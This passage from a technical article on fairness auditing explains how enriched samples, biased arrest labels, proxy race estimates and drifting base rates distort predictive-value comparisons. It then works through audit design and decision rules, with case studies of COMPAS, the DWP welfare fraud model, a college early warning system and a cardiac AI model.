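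Bounds can still answer some questions without that assumption. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure fairness by the gap in flag rates, which can be calculated without outcomes. They show when the data are sufficient to construct an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

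### Samples enriched with positives

When the outcome is rare, auditors often include extra people who have it, which distorts predictive values. The example classifier catches 80% of people with the outcome and flags 10% of the others. In a sample of 500 people with the outcome and 500 without, it produces 400 true positives and 50 false positives, so its PPV is 89% and its FOR is 18%. At a base rate of 10%, the true PPV is 47% and the true FOR is 2.4%.

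Enrichment can also hide a gap in PPV between groups. In the first worked example, this classifier had PPVs of 47% and 77% in groups with base rates of 10% and 30%. If the auditor enriches each group's sample so that half its cases are positive, both PPVs come out at 89%.

The error rates survive enrichment, provided that the auditor draws at random among people with the outcome and among people without it. The correction is therefore to estimate the error rates from the sample and put them into the Bayes formulas with each group's real base rate. Equivalently, the auditor can correct the odds:

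true odds = sample odds × (odds of the outcome in the group) / (odds of the outcome in the sample)

Among flagged people in the sample, 400 had the outcome and 50 did not, so the odds of the outcome are 8. Across everyone, flagged or not, the odds are 1/9 in the group but 1 in the sample. The true odds among flagged people are therefore 8 × 1/9 = 8/9, which is a PPV of 47%.

The corrected PPV is less certain than the uncorrected one appears to be. If the sample has n₁ people with the outcome and n₀ without, and the auditor estimates the base rate π from a separate random sample of m people, then approximately

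standard error = PPV(1 − PPV) × √[ FNR / ((1 − FNR)n₁) + (1 − FPR) / (FPR × n₀) + 1 / (mπ(1 − π)) ]

The last term disappears if the auditor knows the base rate exactly. The table gives the expected estimates and, in brackets, their standard errors in points.

| | Half-positive sample, uncorrected | Corrected, base rate known | Corrected, base rate from 500 people | Random sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
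| PPV | 89% (1.5) | 47% (3.4) | 47% (5.0) | 47% (3.8) |
| FOR | 18% (1.6) | 2.4% (0.2) | 2.4% (0.4) | 2.4% (0.5) |

Enrichment helps most with the FOR, because it supplies about 100 missed cases where a random sample of the same size would have 20. It barely improves the precision of the PPV estimate, whose uncertainty comes mainly from the 50 false positives. If the auditor has to estimate the base rate from 500 people, the PPV estimate is less precise than one from a random sample. An out-of-date base rate adds a systematic error. If the real rate is 8% instead of 10%, the true PPV is 41%.

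Sampling people by their prediction distorts the error rates but not the predictive values. An auditor who checks every flagged case and a random tenth of the unflagged ones can estimate both predictive values directly from the sample, but has to reweight it to estimate the error rates.

### Recorded outcomes that are wrong

Suppose that 70% of flagged people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 70% in the other. An auditor who uses arrest as the outcome will find PPVs of 63% and 49%, although the true PPVs are equal.

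Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examine how much this problem could change the findings about COMPAS. They cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Limited evidence suggests that policing distorts arrest figures for violent crime much less.

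Nobody knows how many offences go unrecorded, so Fogliato and colleagues use a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They assume that there are no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are complete. The only errors are then "hidden recidivists", white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. Their share of all white defendants is α. Fogliato and colleagues concede that the assumptions are implausible, but the assumptions simplify the analysis, and α can also stand for the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

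The true PPV for white defendants depends on how many hidden recidivists COMPAS flagged. If it flagged none of them, the PPV based on arrests is correct. If it flagged all of them, the true value is higher by α divided by the flag rate:

PPV from arrests ≤ true PPV ≤ PPV from arrests + α / flag rate

The same reasoning for unflagged people gives

FOR from arrests ≤ true FOR ≤ FOR from arrests + α / (1 − flag rate)

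Fogliato and colleagues look closely at α = 12%, which would make white defendants' reoffending rate equal to Black defendants' recorded rate of 51%. Applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts gives these ranges.

| | Black defendants, by arrests | White defendants, by arrests | White defendants, if α = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |
| FOR | 35% | 29% | 29% to 47% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
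| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |

The table shows that even if both groups reoffended equally often, white defendants would have had a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate, however the hidden recidivists were divided between flagged and unflagged defendants. This contradicts the conclusion some people drew from the impossibility results, that the gaps in error rates merely reflected different rates of reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues find that for most divisions, the disparities would be larger than the recorded ones.

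Equal reoffending rates would also undermine Northpointe's defence, because full predictive parity would then require equal flag rates, which COMPAS did not have. However the 12% divided, white defendants would have a higher PPV, a higher FOR or both. COMPAS would therefore have understated the risk of some white defendants relative to Black defendants with the same rating, the reverse of the pattern in the arrest records.

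Much smaller errors can change the comparison of predictive values. The PPVs would be equal if 33 of the 854 flagged white defendants were hidden recidivists, and the NPVs would be equal if 98 of the 1,600 unflagged ones were. Together these are about 5% of white defendants, and a higher number in either category would reverse the corresponding gap.

Calibration is similarly fragile. COMPAS passed a standard test for differences in calibration by race, with a p-value of 0.49. Fogliato and colleagues found that COMPAS would fail if there were 20 hidden recidivists, all with a score of 8. That is a worst case, since nothing suggests that hidden recidivists share one score. But 30 would be enough even if the hidden cases at each score numbered at most a tenth of the recorded ones.

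Label errors can also make a fair tool look unfair. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the tool could have been calibrated for reoffending. In that case, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data would make the tool less fair. These calculations cannot establish how many reoffenders escaped arrest, so an auditor needs outside evidence on offending, such as surveys in which people report their own offences.

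### Group membership that is guessed

Auditors often don't know which group people belong to. US law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race except for mortgages. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, report that LinkedIn has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members, and that these members are not a random sample.

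The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which calculates the probability that a person with surname s who lives in area g belongs to race r:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / (sum of the same product over all races)

The probabilities on the right come from census tables. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is false if, for instance, relatives live near each other.

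An auditor can assign each person to the most likely group, or count each person partly in every group, weighted by the probabilities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows why this choice matters with an extreme example about loan approvals, which also works for PPV. A classifier flags 100 people in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70 of those flagged in the rich neighbourhood and 30 of those flagged in the poor one, and the rest belong to group B. Everyone in the rich neighbourhood has the outcome and nobody in the poor one does. The second row of the table changes the example so that the outcome depends on group instead of neighbourhood. The auditor knows only people's neighbourhoods and the share of each group in them.

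| Outcome depends on | True PPVs, A and B | True gap | Gap by assignment | Gap by weighting | Range of possible gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 70% and 30% | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Group only | 70% and 50% | 20 points | 8 points | 3 points | −52 to 68 points |

Assignment exaggerates the gap in the first row because it counts all of the rich neighbourhood as A. Weighting is correct there, but it misses most of the gap in the second row because it treats everyone in a neighbourhood as alike. Chen and colleagues used location alone to guess race in about 17 million US mortgage applications, and found that assignment overstated the gaps in approval rates while weighting understated them. The direction of the error is not always predictable. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) found in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that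 guessed race can either shrink or enlarge the estimated gaps in car insurance prices.

For a weighted PPV, Wastvedt and colleagues trace the bias to two quantities: the average error in the group probabilities among true positives, ε, and among false positives, ε′. If w is the group's weighted PPV and v is the PPV of all flagged people, then

bias = [ (1 − w)vε − w(1 − v)ε′ ] / (group's share of flagged people)

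In the second row of the table, the average probability of belonging to A is 7 points too low among true positives and 10.5 points too high among false positives. The formula gives a bias of −8.4 points, so A's true PPV of 70% is estimated as 61.6%. In practice, an auditor doesn't know these errors but can try a range of plausible values. Wastvedt and colleagues also derive a simpler limit on the bias, but they find it too loose to be useful for PPV and NPV. They add that in very small groups, sampling error will probably be the bigger problem.

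The last column of the table shows what the auditor can establish without further assumptions. In the second example, 64 of the 100 flagged people in the rich neighbourhood have the outcome, and 70 belong to A. Only 30 people there are outside A, so between 34 and 64 of those with the outcome belong to A. In the poor neighbourhood, 56 people have the outcome and 30 belong to A, so between 0 and 30 members of A have it. A's PPV could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 94%, with B's falling from 86% to 26% as A's rises. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such data generally cannot determine gaps in PPV or NPV, and derive the tightest possible bounds. In practice the bounds can be even wider, because census tables describe everyone in an area, not just the people a classifier flags.

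Bounds can still be informative. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, did not observe taxpayers' race but concluded that the US tax authority audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. This is a gap in flag rates. A PPV gap is harder to bound because that also requires working out the racial make-up of the people flagged.

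### Base rates that drift

An audit with complete and correct records can go out of date. If the example classifier's error rates stay the same and the base rate in one group rises from 10% to 15%, the group's PPV rises from 47% to 59% and its FOR from 2.4% to 3.8%. This creates a PPV gap of nearly 12 points with a second group whose base rate stays at 10%, although nobody has changed the classifier. When the outcome takes two years to observe, as in the COMPAS data, an auditor will measure this gap two years late.

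The flag rate gives an earlier warning because it can be calculated without outcomes. In this example it rises from 17% to 20.5%. But it would rise by the same amount if the base rate stayed at 10% and the false positive rate rose from 10% to about 14%, and the PPV would then fall to 39%.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops a way to evaluate a model in a population with no recorded outcomes. It assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of people changes but people with the same features still have the outcome as often as before. That assumption fails if the base rate rises while the error rates stay fixed, because people with the same features then have the outcome more often. The auditor needs outcomes for recently flagged people to tell whether the PPV has risen to 59% or fallen to 39%.

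## Auditing a deployed classifier

An audit of a deployed classifier should end in a decision to repair it, collect more data, monitor it or leave it alone. Noisy estimates make each choice risky. An auditor who picks the groups, the measure and the acceptable gap after seeing the results can often justify whichever decision they prefer.

### What to settle before seeing the outcomes

The auditor first identifies the harm an error causes and who suffers it, because this determines which measure matters most. For example, PPV matters most when a classifier flags people for fraud investigation, and the false omission rate (FOR) matters most when it selects people for extra care.

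The auditor next chooses the groups, the reference group and the margin. The margin should be fixed early because the verdict can depend on it. In the COMPAS data, the 90% interval for the NPV gap ran from 3.4 to 8.9 points. Under Huang and Hooker's equivalence test, this gap fails with a margin of 3 points, is inconclusive with a margin of 5 and passes with a margin of 10.

The margin and the expected predictive values determine the sample size needed. If the smallest group won't include enough people during the audit period, the auditor knows in advance that the audit is unlikely to reach a conclusion about that group, and can extend the period or plan to report no conclusion.

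The auditor also has to specify which version of the classifier the results describe. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends documenting the population, the reporting periods and the full history of updates. If a vendor changes a model in June, a PPV for the whole year combines results from both versions and doesn't describe either one.

### Drawing the sample and reporting the results

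A practical design is to check the flagged cases and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, did this for software that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The software had processed scans of 5,042 patients at a London hospital trust. Two radiologists independently reviewed 200 cases, made up of positives and randomly chosen negatives, and a third settled disagreements. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate of a low false omission rate (FOR).

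The people who record the outcomes should not know what the classifier predicted. For example, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions says that staff who review a request for an advance payment don't see the risk rating from its welfare fraud model and aren't told whether the model referred the request.

For each group, an audit should report the four counts, the base rate, both predictive values and both error rates, with intervals. A model that detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays shows why predictive values alone are not enough. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* gives these results for groups inferred from patients' surnames. The base rate and NPV for the Asian group are calculated from the other figures.

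| | White patients | Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | about 32% |
| PPV | 77% | 51% |
| NPV | 64% | about 76% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 19% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

A flag multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.3 in both groups, so it is about equally strong evidence for Asian patients, and the 26-point PPV gap comes from the difference in base rates. It is more worrying that the model misses more than half of the Asian patients who have the disease. This doesn't show up in the NPV because the disease is less common among them.

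Readers can check a claimed difference in PPV between groups when an audit reports the counts behind it. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* reports consistently higher PPVs for Black patients. With one method of filling in missing data, the model's highest-risk 1% included 9 cancers among 330 Black patients and 28 among 1,414 white patients. The PPVs are 2.7% (95% interval 1.4% to 5.1%) for Black patients and 2.0% (1.4% to 2.8%) for white patients, so chance could easily explain the difference.

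An interval for a gap also has to include the sampling error of both groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.8 points for the COMPAS PPV gap, which implies a standard error of about 1 point. That is the standard error of the Black defendants' PPV alone, so the method appears to treat the white defendants' PPV as exact. Including the error in both PPVs doubles the standard error and widens the interval so that it just reaches zero.

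### What each decision risks

Adjusting a classifier to close a gap that arose by chance can create a real gap. Suppose the example classifier has a true PPV of 47% in both groups, but in the audit only 18 of the small group's 51 flags are correct, a PPV of 35%. Chance produces a PPV this low in about 6% of audits. The developer raises the small group's threshold until its PPV in the audit sample reaches 47%. If this multiplies the true odds that a flag is correct by the same factor as the measured odds, the group's true PPV rises to 59%, 12 points above the other group's. The higher threshold also misses more members of the group who have the outcome, which is a serious harm if flagged people receive help.

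Collecting more data avoids that mistake, but any real harm continues in the meantime. For a very small group, there may never be enough data.

Repeated testing without a correction for multiple comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm. If no true gap exists, an auditor who runs twelve monthly tests on separate data, each at the 5% level, has a 46% chance of finding at least one significant gap.

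Leaving a classifier unchanged is risky when the auditor treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of equality. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns of critical deterioration in children in intensive care. The paper concludes that the model "exhibited fairness" because no difference between groups was statistically significant. But the model caught 83% of the events among white patients and 57% among Black patients, with a p-value of 0.07. The published intervals imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 50 percentage points, which is a reason to collect more data before declaring the model fair.

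### A proposed rule for choosing

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a formal way to choose among these four decisions. Their rule uses four measurements:

- the observed gap
- the probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold for action
- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of relevant cases in the smaller group

Under this rule, auditors recommend repairing the classifier only if an important gap is highly probable, the interval for the gap is narrow and the group has enough cases. If a gap may be important but the interval is wide and the group has too few cases, they recommend collecting more data. They recommend monitoring when the signs of a gap are weaker, and no action otherwise. The cut-offs depend on the consequences of acting and waiting in each setting.

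Fan and Wang tested the rule on gaps in true positive rates, but it can easily be adapted to PPV by counting flagged people as the relevant cases. Suppose an audit of the example classifier finds a PPV gap of 12 points, and the threshold for action is 5 points. With 51 flagged people in one group and 850 in the other, the 95% interval runs from −2 to 26 points. If all gaps were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true gap exceeds 5 points in either direction is 84%. Under the rule, the next step would probably be to collect data. With 850 flagged people in each group, the interval is 7 to 17 points and that probability is over 99%, which supports a repair.

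The rule was compared with simpler ones in simulations. The loss function gives missed bias more weight than false alarms (unnecessary repairs).

| Rule | False alarms | Missed bias | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed gap only | 37.4% | 16.1% | 1.195 |
| Confidence interval only | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.624 |
| Practical threshold only | 29.4% | 30.1% | 1.395 |
| Always repair | 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.505 |
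| Fan and Wang's rule | 3.7% | 4.8% | 0.966 |

Their rule sharply reduces both errors compared with using the observed gap, but reduces the cost by only 19%. Most of the remaining cost probably comes from collecting data and waiting. The row for "always repair" is odd because a rule that always repairs can't miss any bias.

Fan and Wang also tested a calibrated version of the rule under five new sets of conditions. In four, its loss was within 2% of that of the best rule tailored to those conditions. In the fifth, where real bias was very rare, its loss was 54.5% higher because it triggered action too late. They suggest that rare but severe harms may call for precautionary action or data from other sources.

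In 38 audits of standard datasets, a rule based only on the observed gap recommended repair in 32 cases. A new rule recommended repair in 8 of those cases, data collection in 20, and monitoring in 4. Nobody knows which recommendations were right, because the datasets don't record whether a repair was needed. Fan and Wang instead checked whether the recommendations stayed the same when they resampled the data, but a stable recommendation can still be wrong.

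### Repairs to an early warning system

*Fairness Theatre* studied what happens when an institution tries to repair a classifier it can't retrain. Colleges buy early warning systems that flag students at risk of not finishing their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. The researchers trained a replica of such a system on about half of 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They used another 42,138 of the records to test six repairs that changed only the replica's outputs. The paper counts predicted success as the positive outcome, but here a flag means predicted failure.

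One repair, called Modification with Bias Scores, was designed to bring the groups' false positive rates within 5 points of each other. These rates measure how often the system flags students who go on to succeed. The predictive values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 12% | 4% | 23% | 9% |
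| False positive rate | 3% | 0.2% | 7% | 0.5% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 84% | 41% | 73% |
| PPV | 78% | 96% | 79% | 96% |
| FOR | 14% | 19% | 16% | 25% |

The repair met its target by removing most of the flags. It changed 4,842 predictions, and about 3,400 of these changes removed the flag from a student who would not finish. The gap in false omission rate between women and men grew from about 2 points to about 6. An institution that looked only at false positive rates would have recorded the repair as an improvement.

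The false positive rates for women and men were already within 5 points of each other before the repair. The repair was probably needed because of a third group, 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown because they were non-binary, declined to answer or had missing data. Before the repair, the system flagged 6 of the 18 students in this group who succeeded, a false positive rate of 33% (95% interval 12% to 57%). The gap between this group and the others is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. Only about 15 of the 4,842 changed predictions were for students in this group.

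Two other repairs lowered the group's false positive rate from 33% to 28%, a difference of one student. After the same repairs, the classifier missed three more of the 24 students who didn't finish, raising the group's false negative rate from 29% to 42%. The group has too few students for either change to show much about how the repairs would work elsewhere.

Two repairs assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one, and this assumption failed for international students. The system already flagged fewer international than domestic students, and both repairs removed more of their flags. One repair changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their false negative rate from 56% to 77%. Their false omission rate (1 − NPV) rose from about 10% to about 13%, while the rate for domestic students stayed at about 20%. The repair therefore narrowed the NPV gap only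 by making predictions for international students worse.

Another repair gave all groups nearly equal flag rates by flagging about half of all students, far more than advisers could contact. These results come from one college and a replica, so the exact rates may not apply to a vendor's system. But they show that an auditor should test a repair on new data before adopting it, count the predictions it changes and check whether the people affected are better off.

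### A welfare model in live use

The fairness assessment that DWP published in July 2025 covers a year of its fraud model's live use. It compares each group's flag rate and PPV with those of a reference group, and a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 counts as "notable".

| Group | Reference group | Flag rate ratio | PPV ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
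| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the PPV ratio for non-UK nationals. The model flags people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags for the older group are correct only 58% as often as its flags for the younger group. DWP decided to retrain the model because of the age and nationality results, but kept it running and described concerns about discrimination as "minimal". It advised caution about the oldest group, which makes up 0.1% of the data.

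DWP's treatment of couples is harder to defend. DWP called the results for couples "good" because their flag rate and PPV were both lower than for single claimants. But a flag on a couple is right only about a quarter as often as a flag on a single claimant, so PPV parity fails. A lower fraud rate among couples would justify flagging them less often, but not on weaker evidence. Infra-marginality could explain part of the gap in PPV.

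Whether a disparity counts as "notable" also depends on the reference group. The PPV ratio of 0.86 for people aged 45 to 54 isn't notable, but their ratio compared with people aged 25 to 34 is 0.70, which would be notable.

DWP describes the PPVs for non-UK and UK nationals as equivalent. It published no interval for their ratio, 0.97, so readers can't tell whether the data rule out an important difference. Even if the PPVs are equal, and assuming fraud is rare in both groups, legitimate claimants who aren't UK nationals are more than twice as likely as those who are to be flagged.

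DWP could use its random checks to estimate an FOR for each group if they cover enough low-risk requests, but the assessment reports none. The assessment covers only one protected trait, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered the questions about the others.

Outside reviewers disagree about the model. The campaign group Big Brother Watch calls it "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had assured it that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. This assurance doesn't explain the higher flag rate for non-UK nationals, since other inputs may be correlated with nationality.

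DWP also says in its December 2025 public record that it retrains the model if an assessment "identifies statistical disparities". The record sets no minimum size for these disparities, so with about a million requests a year, even trivial differences in flag rates could trigger retraining.

### A heart-disease model, with both predictive values

*Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* (Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues, 2025) provides enough detail to compare both predictive values for a medical model. The model, EchoGo Amyloidosis, analyses ultrasound videos for signs of transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a heart disease. US regulators cleared it for commercial use in November 2024. The study tested it on past records from a US health system rather than in live use, and three of the researchers work for the company that developed it. The published group sizes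 and ratios imply the following counts, and the 95% Wilson intervals are calculated from those counts.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has the disease | 52 | 85 |
| Flagged, does not have it | 43 | 203 |
| Not flagged, has the disease | 7 | 18 |
| Not flagged, does not have it | 200 | 2,360 |
| Base rate | 19.5% | 3.9% |
| PPV | 55% (45% to 64%) | 30% (25% to 35%) |
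| NPV | 96.6% (93.2% to 98.4%) | 99.2% (98.8% to 99.5%) |
| False positive rate | 18% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 12% (6% to 23%) | 17% (11% to 26%) |

The PPV gap is 25 points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 36, so a flag is clearly stronger evidence of disease for Black patients. The NPV gap is much smaller in points but probably matters more, because the main harm is a missed diagnosis. The false omission rate (FOR) is 3.4% for Black patients and 0.8% for white patients. The 90% interval for the difference is 1.0 to 5.4 points, so an equivalence test with a 5-point margin is inconclusive. The ratio of the two FORs is 4.5, and its 90% interval starts at about 2.2, so the model fails if the largest acceptable ratio is 1.25.

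The difference in base rates explains the NPV gap. If Black patients had the same error rates as white patients, their FOR would be 4.4%, higher than the actual 3.4%. Because Black patients have both a higher PPV and a higher FOR, lowering the threshold for them would tend to narrow both gaps. A hospital that didn't want to set thresholds by race could offer further tests to any unflagged patient with other signs of the disease.

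Hourmozdi and colleagues prioritized the false negative rate and concluded that the risk of harm from racial bias was low. But the 95% interval for the difference in false negative rates runs from 16 percentage points lower for Black patients to 7 points higher, so the study can't show which group's cases the model misses more often.

The sample limits the conclusions too. The researchers chose 19 comparison patients per case to produce an overall base rate of about 5%. If the real odds of disease in each group were half those in the sample, the PPVs would be 38% and 17%, and the FORs 1.7% and 0.4%. The ratio of the FORs would hardly change. The researchers also excluded 1,432 of 4,800 patients because at least one of the two ultrasound models tested gave no usable prediction. A hospital that treated such patients as unflagged would miss more cases.

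### What current rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. Like the four-fifths rule, the audit compares selection rates, by sex, race and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, it compares how often each group scores above the median. Neither measures whether the people a tool selects do the job well, so a tool can pass with very different PPVs across groups. The city's rules let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of the noisiest comparisons but leaves those groups unchecked.

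The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. As Fan and Wang note, the Act requires organisations to identify, evaluate and reduce risks to fundamental rights throughout a system's life. Providers must also examine their data for bias and document the system's accuracy, including for particular groups where appropriate. The Act doesn't require predictive parity or set a maximum gap between groups. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

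Some public bodies have run classifiers without auditing them for bias. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found that Rotterdam had never tested whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's family benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, uses a bias detection tool designed for when data on protected groups are unavailable. Such a tool can point to groups worth investigating, but it can't compare predictive values across protected groups.

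### What audit software reports

The main software packages differ in whether they compare predictive values and whether they report uncertainty by default.

| Software | Comparison of predictive values | Uncertainty by default |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Ratios of PPVs and of FORs | None; significance tests are optional |
| Fairlearn | No ready-made measure, but users can supply one | None; bootstrap intervals are optional |
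| AI Fairness 360 | PPV and NPV by group, and gaps in one minus each | None |
| fairmetrics | Differences and ratios for both PPV and NPV | 95% bootstrap intervals |

Of the four, fairmetrics comes closest to meeting the needs of a predictive-value audit. *Fairmetrics* (2025) lists PPV parity and NPV parity as separate criteria, alongside comparisons of flag rates and error rates. For small groups, an auditor should replace its bootstrap intervals with Wilson or beta-binomial intervals.

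A package's default settings can also affect the result of an audit. Hourmozdi and colleagues used the default tolerance in Aequitas, which accepts a false negative rate up to 25% higher in one group, and gave no reason specific to heart disease for doing so. Users of any of these packages still have to choose a margin that fits the harm.
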